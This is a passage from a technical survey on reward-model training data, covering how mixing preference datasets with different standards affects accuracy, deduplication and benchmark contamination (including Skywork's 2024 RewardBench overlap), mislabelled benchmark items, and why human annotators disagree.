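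Some of these differences may come from the prompts rather than the annotators, since a joke suits a Reddit thread better than a request for medical advice. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Examples suggested that they disliked the mentions because they were irrelevant to the user's question. A reward model could still apply that penalty to questions about the environment. Across the datasets, annotators generally preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting.

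A reward model can learn a standard from a source only if the source's paired responses differ on that standard. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that bold and italic text was relevant in 60% of pairs from chatbot-arena data but in only 2% of pairs from PRISM. In an equal mixture of the two, the arena votes would almost entirely determine how the reward model treats bold text, regardless of what PRISM's annotators prefer. The arena votes also showed no clear preference for polite responses, unlike the other datasets compared, and did little to encourage less harmful ones.

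### When mixing hurts and when it helps

The most direct evidence that mixing data can hurt is in *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), which trained reward models on preference data for roleplay, chitchat and text creation, separately and in every combination. The table shows their accuracy on each category.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the category tested | 56.7% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
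| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Adding other categories lowered accuracy every time, but even the best of these models was only 8 points above chance. Training on all three categories removed about 70% of the roleplay model's advantage over guessing, 65% of the chitchat model's and 40% of the text-creation model's. Differences of two or three points could also be due to chance unless the test set is large. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The consistent drop across categories is therefore stronger evidence than any single result.

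It is less clear that conflicting standards caused the drop. Quan's annotators followed written guidelines, and two people judged each item and settled disagreements by discussion. The categories do call for different qualities, such as empathy in roleplay and readability in text creation. But the reward model had only 1.8 billion parameters and a few thousand examples per category, over 98% of them in Chinese, so it may have lacked the capacity or the data to learn three tasks at once.

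Larger experiments often find the opposite. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, using the votes on answers as labels. The model trained on the question-and-answer site StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% and predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as the model trained on the whole site, so what it learned from mathematics answers evidently carried over to ordinary chat.

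*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets, using seven benchmarks. A model trained on a mixture made for the language model OLMo 2 averaged 69.4%, while one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 61.7%. The arena-trained model did better on only one benchmark, a test of agreement with human preferences, where it scored 69.4% to the other model's 63.1%. That benchmark also consists of Chatbot Arena votes, so it applies the same standard as the arena-trained model's training data. The datasets also differ in size and response quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

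Developers can avoid some conflicts by pooling sources with similar standards. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia trained one reward model on 82,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and its own generated data. The two HelpSteer datasets come from related annotation projects. For the generated data, the team paired good responses from a weaker model with bad ones from a stronger model, produced, for example, by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. These pairs teach the reward model to value relevance over polish, a preference few HelpSteer annotators would dispute.

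### Why more data did not improve subjective preferences

*WorldPM* tests whether conflicting standards matter less as models and datasets grow, and its main experiment is unusually large. The team collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. They measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

Loss on adversarial tests, where the rejected response looks good but contains a factual error or misses the question, fell steadily with more data at every model size. Results on objective tests, such as mathematics, code and science questions with known answers, depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all.

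On subjective tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose, whether the judges were Chatbot Arena voters, HelpSteer2's trained annotators, or GPT-4. Without an adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The team hypothesizes that StackExchange voters and these judges prefer different things, particularly in style. The reward models relied less on length as training went on. Early in training, they correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Almost all later improvement came from the second group. A model that has learned to rely less on length will seem to get worse if the judge in the test favors longer answers.

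To check this, the researchers predicted each subjective label from the reward gap and differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. This adjustment changed the results considerably for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and its effect grew with model size and the amount of training data. After the adjustment, the largest model outperformed the middle one except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Additional training data still didn't help, which the researchers leave as an open question.

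Style therefore explains only part of the result. On HelpSteer2, the loss didn't improve with more data, and adjusting for style made almost no difference. HelpSteer2's annotators may differ from StackExchange's voters on something other than length and formatting, or the model may already predict the annotators' labels nearly as well as any model could.

The team's best-of-N experiment provides better evidence of a conflict of standards. The reward models chose among 256 responses to each prompt, and two LLM-judged benchmarks scored the choices. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, while Alpaca Eval's is instructed only to pick the answer people would prefer and tends to reward length. Scores on Arena Hard kept improving until about 10 million training pairs, but the 72-billion-parameter model's score on Alpaca Eval peaked at 600,000 and then declined.

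Training on sources in sequence can preserve what a model learns from forum data while letting a later source set the standard. After further training on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter forum model scored 86.6% on a test of misleading responses, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena voters rose from 63.3% to 64.9%. The benefit was generally smaller when the final source was an 800,000-pair public mixture, and a few scores fell. When UltraFeedback was the final source, for instance, the RewardBench safety score was 89.5% with forum training and 91.8% without it.

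### Separate models for separate standards

The simplest way to keep standards apart is to train a separate reward model for each. Meta did this in *Llama 2* (2023), with one model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two sometimes conflict. The most helpful answer to a dangerous question, for example, may be the least safe. This method requires knowing which standard annotators used for each label. Meta knew because it had collected the two sets of preferences separately.

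Meta deliberately chose a different mix of data for each reward model. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness pairs, plus samples from its safety data and from public datasets. The safety model's training set was 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Including that 10% particularly improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. The team saw no harm from including public datasets.

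Each model beat the other on its own test, but the helpfulness model had the larger lead. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. These results show that the two standards differ, but not how well a single model trained on all the data would have done.

Training and running two models takes about twice as much computation as one, and developers need a rule for choosing which score to use. Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the responses flagged on Meta's safety test were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses were missed, so the tags mattered too.

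Combining scores this way is also somewhat arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't give two models a common scale. Under Meta's rule, a safe but unhelpful response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 ranks below an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.10. The mismatch can be far larger between models from different developers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work internally, reports average reward gaps of 4 to 10 for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, so adding their raw scores would leave ArmoRM with almost no influence.

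### Telling one model which standard to apply

A conditional reward model removes the need for a second model by including the criterion in the input. The Shanghai AI Laboratory describes one in *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). Each kind of data gets its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and one model learns to score responses differently depending on the prompt. The reward model starts from a language model that already follows instructions, so it should be able to interpret the criterion from the start. The prompts add negligible computation, but developers must attach the right one to every training pair and to every response they later score.

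In the worked example, this would let the model learn a gap of 1.4 under A's instruction and −0.8 under B's. The two sources in that example contained the same kinds of pairs, but in practice each standard tends to come with its own prompts, so the model may learn to recognise the prompts and ignore the instruction.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF. In the original dataset, annotators judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and provocative ones for harmlessness. The researchers used a version with synthetic labels that also scored each kind of prompt by the other standard. This let them vary how often the standard matched the prompt, from 100%, as in the original, down to 50%. They told every reward model which standard applied.

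When standard and prompt always matched in the training data, the models did well on new pairs of the same kind. They all scored just below 55% on the opposite combination, such as judging a provocative prompt for helpfulness. Accuracy there rose as the training data included more mismatched pairs. A model that received the standard as part of its input, which is closer to InternLM2's design, did worse than one with a shared core and a separate output for each standard. The best model was a version of the latter that also penalised the shared core for containing information about which standard was in use.

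Developers therefore need some prompts that people have judged by more than one standard, in addition to knowing the source of every label. The original HH-RLHF has no such prompts. The exact accuracies might differ with human labels, which may be harder to learn than synthetic ones. But the basic difficulty would remain, because no pair in the original data shows how a harmlessness judge would rate an ordinary request.

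### Several scores and a gate

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, the model that labelled the Magpie pairs. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which it learned from eight datasets. A small network called a gate sets each rating's weight based on the prompt, and the final score is the weighted sum. Verbosity could therefore lower the score of an answer to a factual question without lowering the score of a short story.

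This design requires each training example to have a numerical rating for a named quality, not just a choice between two responses. That rules out most forum votes and arena data. Training takes very little compute. The developers ran a language model over the data once, saved its internal representations, and fitted the ratings by linear regression on an ordinary processor. They trained the gate on a single graphics card.

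Explicit ratings help because qualities often occur together, and separate ratings keep them distinct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relabelled UltraFeedback using a known formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained ordinary single-score models on the new labels. Models trained on data where the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback itself, were 67.8% accurate on new pairs of the same kind but 59.7% accurate on pairs where one quality tended to rise as the other fell. Training on uncorrelated data raised accuracy on the latter pairs to 64.5%.

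Conflicts between sources can still affect the gate because it learns its weights from preference pairs. If two sources weight correctness and brevity differently on similar prompts, the gate averages the two weightings, as a single-score model would.

### Expert modules

A mixture of experts divides the scoring among several modules, and a router sets each one's weight. Quan built DMoERM this way in response to the category-mixing results. Its router assigns each prompt to one of five task categories, and each category has its own reward model. Within a category, five or six small add-on modules each specialise in one quality, and a final network combines their outputs.

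DMoERM needs a category label for each prompt and a separate judgment of every pair on each quality. Quan got the judgments from Baidu's Ernie Bot for about $3,000, and estimates that ChatGPT would have cost ten times as much. Training the model for one category took about 80 hours on an A100 graphics processor, eight times as long as an ordinary reward model.

The gains from DMoERM were larger than the losses from mixing. Accuracy on roleplay rose from 56% to 68%, and across all categories DMoERM beat the alternatives by 6 to 8 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from separating qualities rather than tasks, since a version without the division into categories came second. On single qualities in roleplay, the modules were 80% to 86% accurate. This accuracy may be high partly because a language model supplied the test labels, and language models tend to be more consistent than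 people.

Other designs try to infer the standards without having them specified. In *PrefMoE* (2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues use four experts and a router that learns from the preference labels alone, with no record of who gave them. They tested it on simulated robots, with annotators comparing two recordings of movement, so the results are only indirectly relevant to language. On locomotion tasks, robots trained with PrefMoE averaged 84.3 points, against 77.4 with the same design and a single expert. The advantage was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and large with labels from 100. It disappeared on tasks where annotators looked for the same thing, such as whether the robot had opened a door.

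That pattern suggests that the experts capture differences between annotators and that the gain isn't only due to having more parameters. But the only input to PrefMoE's router is the recording, so when two annotators disagree about the same pair, it can't apply a different standard for each and has to average them. The same is true of any router whose only input is the prompt and response. In the example of detail and brevity, a model with such a router could match at most 60% of the labels, however many experts it had.

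Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained reward models with five experts on SHP's Reddit comments, without telling them which forum each comment came from. Ordinary experts raised accuracy from 70.7% to 72.9%. But the router used all five almost equally, and they were no better on "their" topics than the average expert, so the gain evidently didn't come from keeping standards apart.

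When the researchers added penalties to make the router choose between experts and the experts differ from one another, the experts specialised in academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. Accuracy fell to 70.2%, partly because the router often failed to pick the best expert for broad topics. But the specialisation later helped the model adapt to new people. Given 50 examples of a new person's preferences, it improved by 25.8 points on a personalisation benchmark by adjusting only its router, compared with 9.6 points for ordinary experts.

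A few examples of that kind are necessary whenever a standard was missing from the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object that separate reward models require a fixed list of groups and new training for each added group. They propose a model that infers a person's standard from examples in its input, and prove that it can't always do so from binary choices, even with unlimited examples. The model can overcome this limit if the examples also include how long the person took to decide, which indicates how strong the preference was. The proof covers only a simplified one-layer network. Ordinary logistic regression can recover the same kind of reward function from enough binary choices, so the limit comes from that network, not the labels.

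## Duplicated data, shared origins and leakage into benchmarks

Many pairs in a preference mixture overlap, so the number of pairs overestimates how much separate evidence the mixture contains. Two pairs can be identical, share a prompt but have different responses, or contain the same two responses with opposite labels. Different sources can also take their prompts from the same older dataset or their labels from the same LLM judge. Training pairs can overlap with a benchmark's test items too, so the reward model's score may overstate how well it judges unfamiliar text.

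### Copies act as hidden weights

The loss is summed over rows, so a pair that appears five times counts five times as much as a pair that appears once. Suppose a mixture has 50,000 pairs that appear once and 10,000 that appear five times each, perhaps because several public collections include the same older dataset. The repeated pairs are a sixth of the 60,000 distinct pairs but half of the 100,000 rows.

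The effective sample size measures the cost of such unequal weights. It is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For this mixture, the effective sample size is 100,000² / (50,000 × 1² + 10,000 × 5²), or about 33,000. Deleting the 40,000 extra copies raises it to 60,000, so the smaller dataset is more informative. The formula assumes that distinct pairs are independent and equally noisy, so it is only a rough guide to how a neural network learns. In one pass over the original mixture, the model also sees each copied pair five times, which gives it more chances to memorise any wrong labels among them.

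Pairs that share only a prompt overlap less completely. OpenAI collected between four and nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, Lambert notes. Four responses make six possible pairs and nine make 36, so without the team's rule of equal weight per prompt, some prompts would have had six times the influence of others. If each prompt supplies m pairs and the correlation between two of them is ρ, then N pairs are worth about

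N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Preference 700K, UltraFeedback has about 5.3 pairs per prompt. With a correlation of 0.3, its 340,025 pairs would be worth about 148,000 independent ones, and with a correlation of 1 only about 64,000, one for each prompt. The true correlation is unknown.

When the same two responses appear with opposite labels, the labels push the learned reward gap in opposite directions. One label each way gives a gap of 0, and three against one gives a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. If the four labels are honest votes from four people, the split is useful information about how close the two responses are.

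*Skywork-Reward-V2* treated rows as duplicates if they had the same conversation history, chosen response and rejected response, and kept only one copy. A pair with the opposite label has its chosen and rejected responses swapped, so it stays in. If four people judged the same pair and split three to one, this rule would keep one label each way and erase the majority. Exact deduplication makes sense for rows copied from one collection into another, but it also discards repeated judgments by different people, and the two can't be told apart from the text alone.

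### Sources and models with the same ancestors

Deleting identical rows doesn't make the remaining sources independent. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which traces how datasets for training language models derive from one another, reports that data made from scratch is scarce and that most datasets are closely linked through reuse. Preference datasets also reuse one another. For example, the Skywork-Reward-V2 mixture draws on more than 40 public sources, including the whole Preference 700K mixture.

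Sharing a judge across sources is more harmful than sharing prompts, because the judge's errors repeat in each source instead of averaging out. Suppose an LLM judge picks the worse response in 60% of pairs of a certain type. Adding a second source labeled by the same judge leaves the error rate at 60%, so the reward model still learns to prefer the worse response. Adding an equal number of such pairs from annotators with a 20% error rate would cut the combined rate to 40%, and the reward model would learn to prefer the better response.

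Reward models also share origins. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench directly or indirectly used the same base model or trained on closely similar data. Many were derived from the Skywork team's own first models or from the dataset used to train them. The team takes this as a sign that progress in open reward models had stalled since September 2024.

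It also means that the top of the leaderboard provided far fewer than 20 independent tests of what works. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a variant of the first Skywork models, scored 94.4% on RewardBench, about the same as Skywork's revised 27-billion-parameter model (94.3%). Across seven benchmarks, however, QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 65.0%, while Skywork's model averaged 71.2%.

### How developers look for leaked test items

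Contamination is overlap between training and test data. The usual way to find it is n-gram matching, which means searching for shared runs of n consecutive words (n-grams). A developer lists every run of, say, 13 words in the training and test prompts, then removes any training pair whose prompt shares a run with a test prompt.

Filters that match short runs of words produce false alarms. "What is the greatest common divisor of" is seven words long, so a 7-gram filter flags every problem that opens this way, whatever numbers follow. A 13-gram filter avoids this, but it can't flag test prompts of 12 words or fewer, such as "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" from RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs that differ in small errors and in style.

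Skywork-Reward-V2 first applied a 13-gram filter to prompts. About 23% of the samples it flagged were, on inspection, false alarms. The paper then searched both prompts and responses for runs of 5 to 13 words, and used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to discard matches that were only common phrases. The model classified none of the newly flagged samples as real contamination. With 40 million pairs to choose from, losing some usable data to false alarms does little harm.

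Missed leaks are the bigger worry. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that an LLM can easily paraphrase a test prompt, and that n-gram matching can miss a multiple-choice question if someone has shuffled the options or written "a." in place of "A)". *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports widespread benchmark leakage in datasets for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It may even underestimate the leakage, because its similarity search rated some multiple-choice versions of test questions with nearly identical content as only about 80% similar to the originals.

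Developers can also trace which datasets a new one was built from. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) did this and found contamination involving 19 datasets and five benchmarks. One of the datasets, Caco-1.3M, inherited a 38% contamination rate from the datasets it incorporated. The same can happen with preference data. Lambert reports that UltraFeedback shares prompts with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Any mixture that includes UltraFeedback can inherit that overlap.

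### The Skywork contamination of 2024

In September 2024, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI released about 80,000 preference pairs selected from public datasets, along with two reward models trained on them. The larger model took first place on RewardBench. Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, then showed that thousands of the training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, about 5,000 of them from a single source, Magpie Ultra.

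The leak was surprising because Magpie prompts are supposed to be new, since a chat model generates them from an empty conversation template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model behind Magpie Ultra, on some RewardBench prompts and that the model then reproduced them. Some RewardBench prompts had themselves come from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, through another benchmark.

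Lambert's script flagged any shared run of at least seven words. It matched 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, including 233 in mathematics and 297 in code. The code matches are spread almost evenly over six programming languages, so they are probably about 50 problems that the benchmark repeats in each language. Liu and colleagues used the same script to check other datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts matched |
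|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

The team made version 0.2, which has about 77,000 pairs, by deleting the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. This removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, but two thirds of the matched test prompts still had at least one match in the remaining data. Preference 700K, which many other models on the leaderboard had used, matched more of the benchmark than Skywork's data did even before the deletion.

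The team then retrained both models on version 0.2. Their RewardBench scores went up:

| Model and data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

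Both models scored higher on Reasoning after the leak was removed. If the leak had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them, especially in Reasoning, which contains the mathematics and code prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the deleted pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. They also tried deleting every pair with a matching prompt, and the results barely changed.

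A likely reason for the lack of inflation is that only prompts had leaked. Magpie Ultra has its own responses and labels, so a reward model that memorised one of these pairs would still have no label for the two responses it has to compare on RewardBench.

### The same models on seven benchmarks

The rise on RewardBench doesn't mean the cleaned data produced better reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for both versions on six more benchmarks. In the table, PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task, and JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions.

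| Benchmark | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1% | 71.8% | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 60.3% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| RMB | 69.2% | 66.6% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| RM-Bench | 71.8% | 64.7% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| JudgeBench | 62.0% | 62.9% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
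| Average | 70.1% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% |

The smaller model's average fell by one point, while the larger model's rose by 0.7. Nearly all of the fall comes from RM-Bench, and without that benchmark the smaller model's average is 69.9% for both versions. The RM-Bench result is odd because the retrained 8B model scored lower on the easy pairs, where the better response also has the more polished style, than on pairs with matching styles (70.5% against 74.2%). Every other model in the team's comparison scored higher on the easy pairs. This suggests a quirk of one training run more than a general effect of removing the leaked prompts.

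Differences this small are also close to the noise level. In a separate experiment, the Skywork team trained reward models on three similar subsets of its data, and their average scores differed by up to 0.6 points. On RewardBench alone, a score near 93% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the gains after decontamination. Each version had only one reported training run per model size, and the deletion changed the balance of topics as well as the amount of overlap.

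The comparison is decent evidence that these leaked prompts didn't inflate the RewardBench scores by much. It provides little evidence about contamination in which the test responses and their labels also leak, and it can't rule out leakage through the base model. If Meta did train its Llama models on the prompts, Skywork's 8B model had been exposed to them before its preference training began, and filtering the preference data could not undo that. Comparing accuracy on matched and unmatched test prompts would have been a sharper test, but Liu and colleagues report only category scores.

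### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Test labels contain errors of their own, and builders of new benchmarks often copy them from older ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The probability that a model agrees with an item's label is

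P(agrees) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models agree with the label at rate c and very strong ones at rate d. For a correct label, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better. That happens when stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones.

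They flagged 874 items, or about 5% of those they could fit. As a check, they gave GPT-5.4 several models' arguments for and against each label. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. The rates below, for the four benchmarks that test reward models and LLM judges, exclude items on which all the language models agreed, so the shares of the full benchmarks are lower.

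| Benchmark | Items flagged | Most affected part |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 4% | Chat (13%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 10% | Precise instructions (21%) |
| RM-Bench | 7% | Hard chat pairs (32%) |
| JudgeBench | 9% | Knowledge (14%) |

Mechanical labelling rules are the most common cause of apparent label errors. In RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, the chosen response is correct but terse, and the rejected one is detailed but contains a deliberately inserted error. If the error is small, the detailed response may still be better. In RewardBench 2's precise instruction tasks, a response can pass the automatic check on its wording but miss the point of the request. Some of these cases reflect a difference in standards more than an error, since a benchmark may legitimately test only whether a response obeys the constraint.

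Other errors came from the source datasets, such as wrong answer keys in the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Some items also have no best answer. In the checkers question, for example, both responses wrongly treat the question as a request about domestic violence and refuse to help.

A flag is a reason to review an item but doesn't prove that the item contains an error. Six of the flagged items are from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that two other experts each had to answer correctly. Strong models had probably given the same plausible wrong answer to these. GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so its verdicts could be wrong in the same way.

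Even so, the flagged labels cast doubt on very high scores. Dong and colleagues' reward model scored 99.4% on RewardBench's Chat category, so it differed from the benchmark on only about two prompts. It must have matched nearly all of the 26 labels that Land and Bikel flagged in that category.

### Signs of overfitting in a leading model

A good judge should usually reject wrong labels, so a model that agrees with many of a benchmark's wrong labels may have overfit to it. Most of the reward models that Land and Bikel tested agreed with about 38% of the labels flagged as wrong on preference benchmarks, much like other language models. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led RewardBench 2, which agreed with 78%. If those rates held for every flagged item in RewardBench 2, the difference would add about 4 points to the model's score, twice its lead over the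 runner-up.

Land and Bikel suggest that test items may have entered the training data by accident, or that the developers may have tuned their data and models to the public benchmarks. The model may also have learned the same labelling habits from related sources.

Zhilin Wang also tested five Skywork models on JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs, which come with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Deleting the instruction and the repeated letters leaves the question and answer intact, so it shouldn't affect a reward model that judges correctness. Four of the models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, an experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 whose training data included extra pairs with reversed labels, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of about 21 pairs. That put it below the version trained without those extra pairs, which scored 70.1%. The drop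 suggests that the experimental model had learned JudgeBench's format, though not necessarily its answers.

The base model may be part of the explanation. Trained on the same pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8% across the seven benchmarks, while one built on the newer Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 79.3%. Wang suspects that some contamination came from an interaction between Llama and the preference data. Skywork has not released the training data for these models, so outsiders can't search it for the test items.

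## Why human annotators disagree

When several people judge the same preference pair, developers usually record the majority's choice and discard the rest. This treats the minority as wrong, which is only sometimes true.

### Four causes of a split vote

In the MultiPref dataset, four people judged each pair of responses. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of annotators disagreeing about length. If three people chose the long answer and one chose the short one, that split could have any of four causes.

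An annotator who disagrees with the others may have made a mistake, perhaps by skimming a long answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes annotators' errors to gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases, among other factors. Collecting more votes per pair reduces such errors. If each annotator independently gets 20% of pairs wrong, a majority vote of three gets only 10.4% wrong.

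Annotators may also disagree because the two answers are about equally good, so small things decide each person's choice. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) predicts disagreement when a prompt allows several correct answers and when the two responses paraphrase each other. More votes would only confirm the near-tie, so it makes more sense to record the split than to label one answer as better.

Annotators may read the instructions differently. When asked to pick the more "helpful" answer, one person may look for information and another for something to act on. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so the developer has to rewrite the instructions to resolve the disagreement, because collecting more votes won't.

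Finally, people may understand the task in the same way but want different things. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. A majority vote removes such minority views just as it removes errors. If 60% of people prefer the longer of two answers, a panel of 101 will choose it about 98% of the time, and the label will not reflect the other 40%. The developer must decide whose preference the model should follow, or keep the individual votes and model the groups separately.

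### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Some of it is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people compare 100 pairs in which response A always comes from a stronger model than response B. Both choose A in 70 pairs, both choose B in 10, and they disagree on the other 20, each choosing A in 10 of them. Their raw agreement is 80%. But each chose A 80 times, and two people who chose A at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had chosen A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

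Some datasets also record how strongly each person preferred a response. For these ratings, quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", a disagreement between the two extremes counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring steps.

The table includes the HH-RLHF rate mentioned earlier, along with figures from Zhang and colleagues and from Gooding and Mansoor's *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The summaries come from a dataset that OpenAI released in 2020.

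| Dataset | Whose judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 63% raw |
| OpenAI summaries, all pairs | All annotators | 72% raw |
| OpenAI summaries, hardest comparisons | Researchers | about 65% raw |
| OpenAI summaries, easiest comparisons | Researchers | about 80% raw |
| MultiPref | Crowd workers, four per pair | 0.27 weighted kappa |
| HelpSteer2 | Crowd workers, three to five per pair | 0.39 weighted kappa |

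If chance agreement is 50%, the raw rates of 63% and 72% correspond to ordinary kappas of 0.26 and 0.44, which aren't directly comparable with the weighted kappas. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that Nvidia left out of the public dataset because annotators disagreed too much, so agreement in the public version should be higher.

Low agreement limits how accurate a reward model can appear on such labels, but these statistics don't explain why people disagreed. One clue comes from the summaries, where agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed their comparisons. Conversation would rarely resolve deep differences in values, so most of these disagreements were probably mistakes, near-ties or different readings of the task, though some people may have given way to be agreeable.

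### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

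The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 contested pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
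| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one ambiguous prompt, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the server's strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who wanted a role-play would choose differently from those who wanted a simulation, without either group being wrong.

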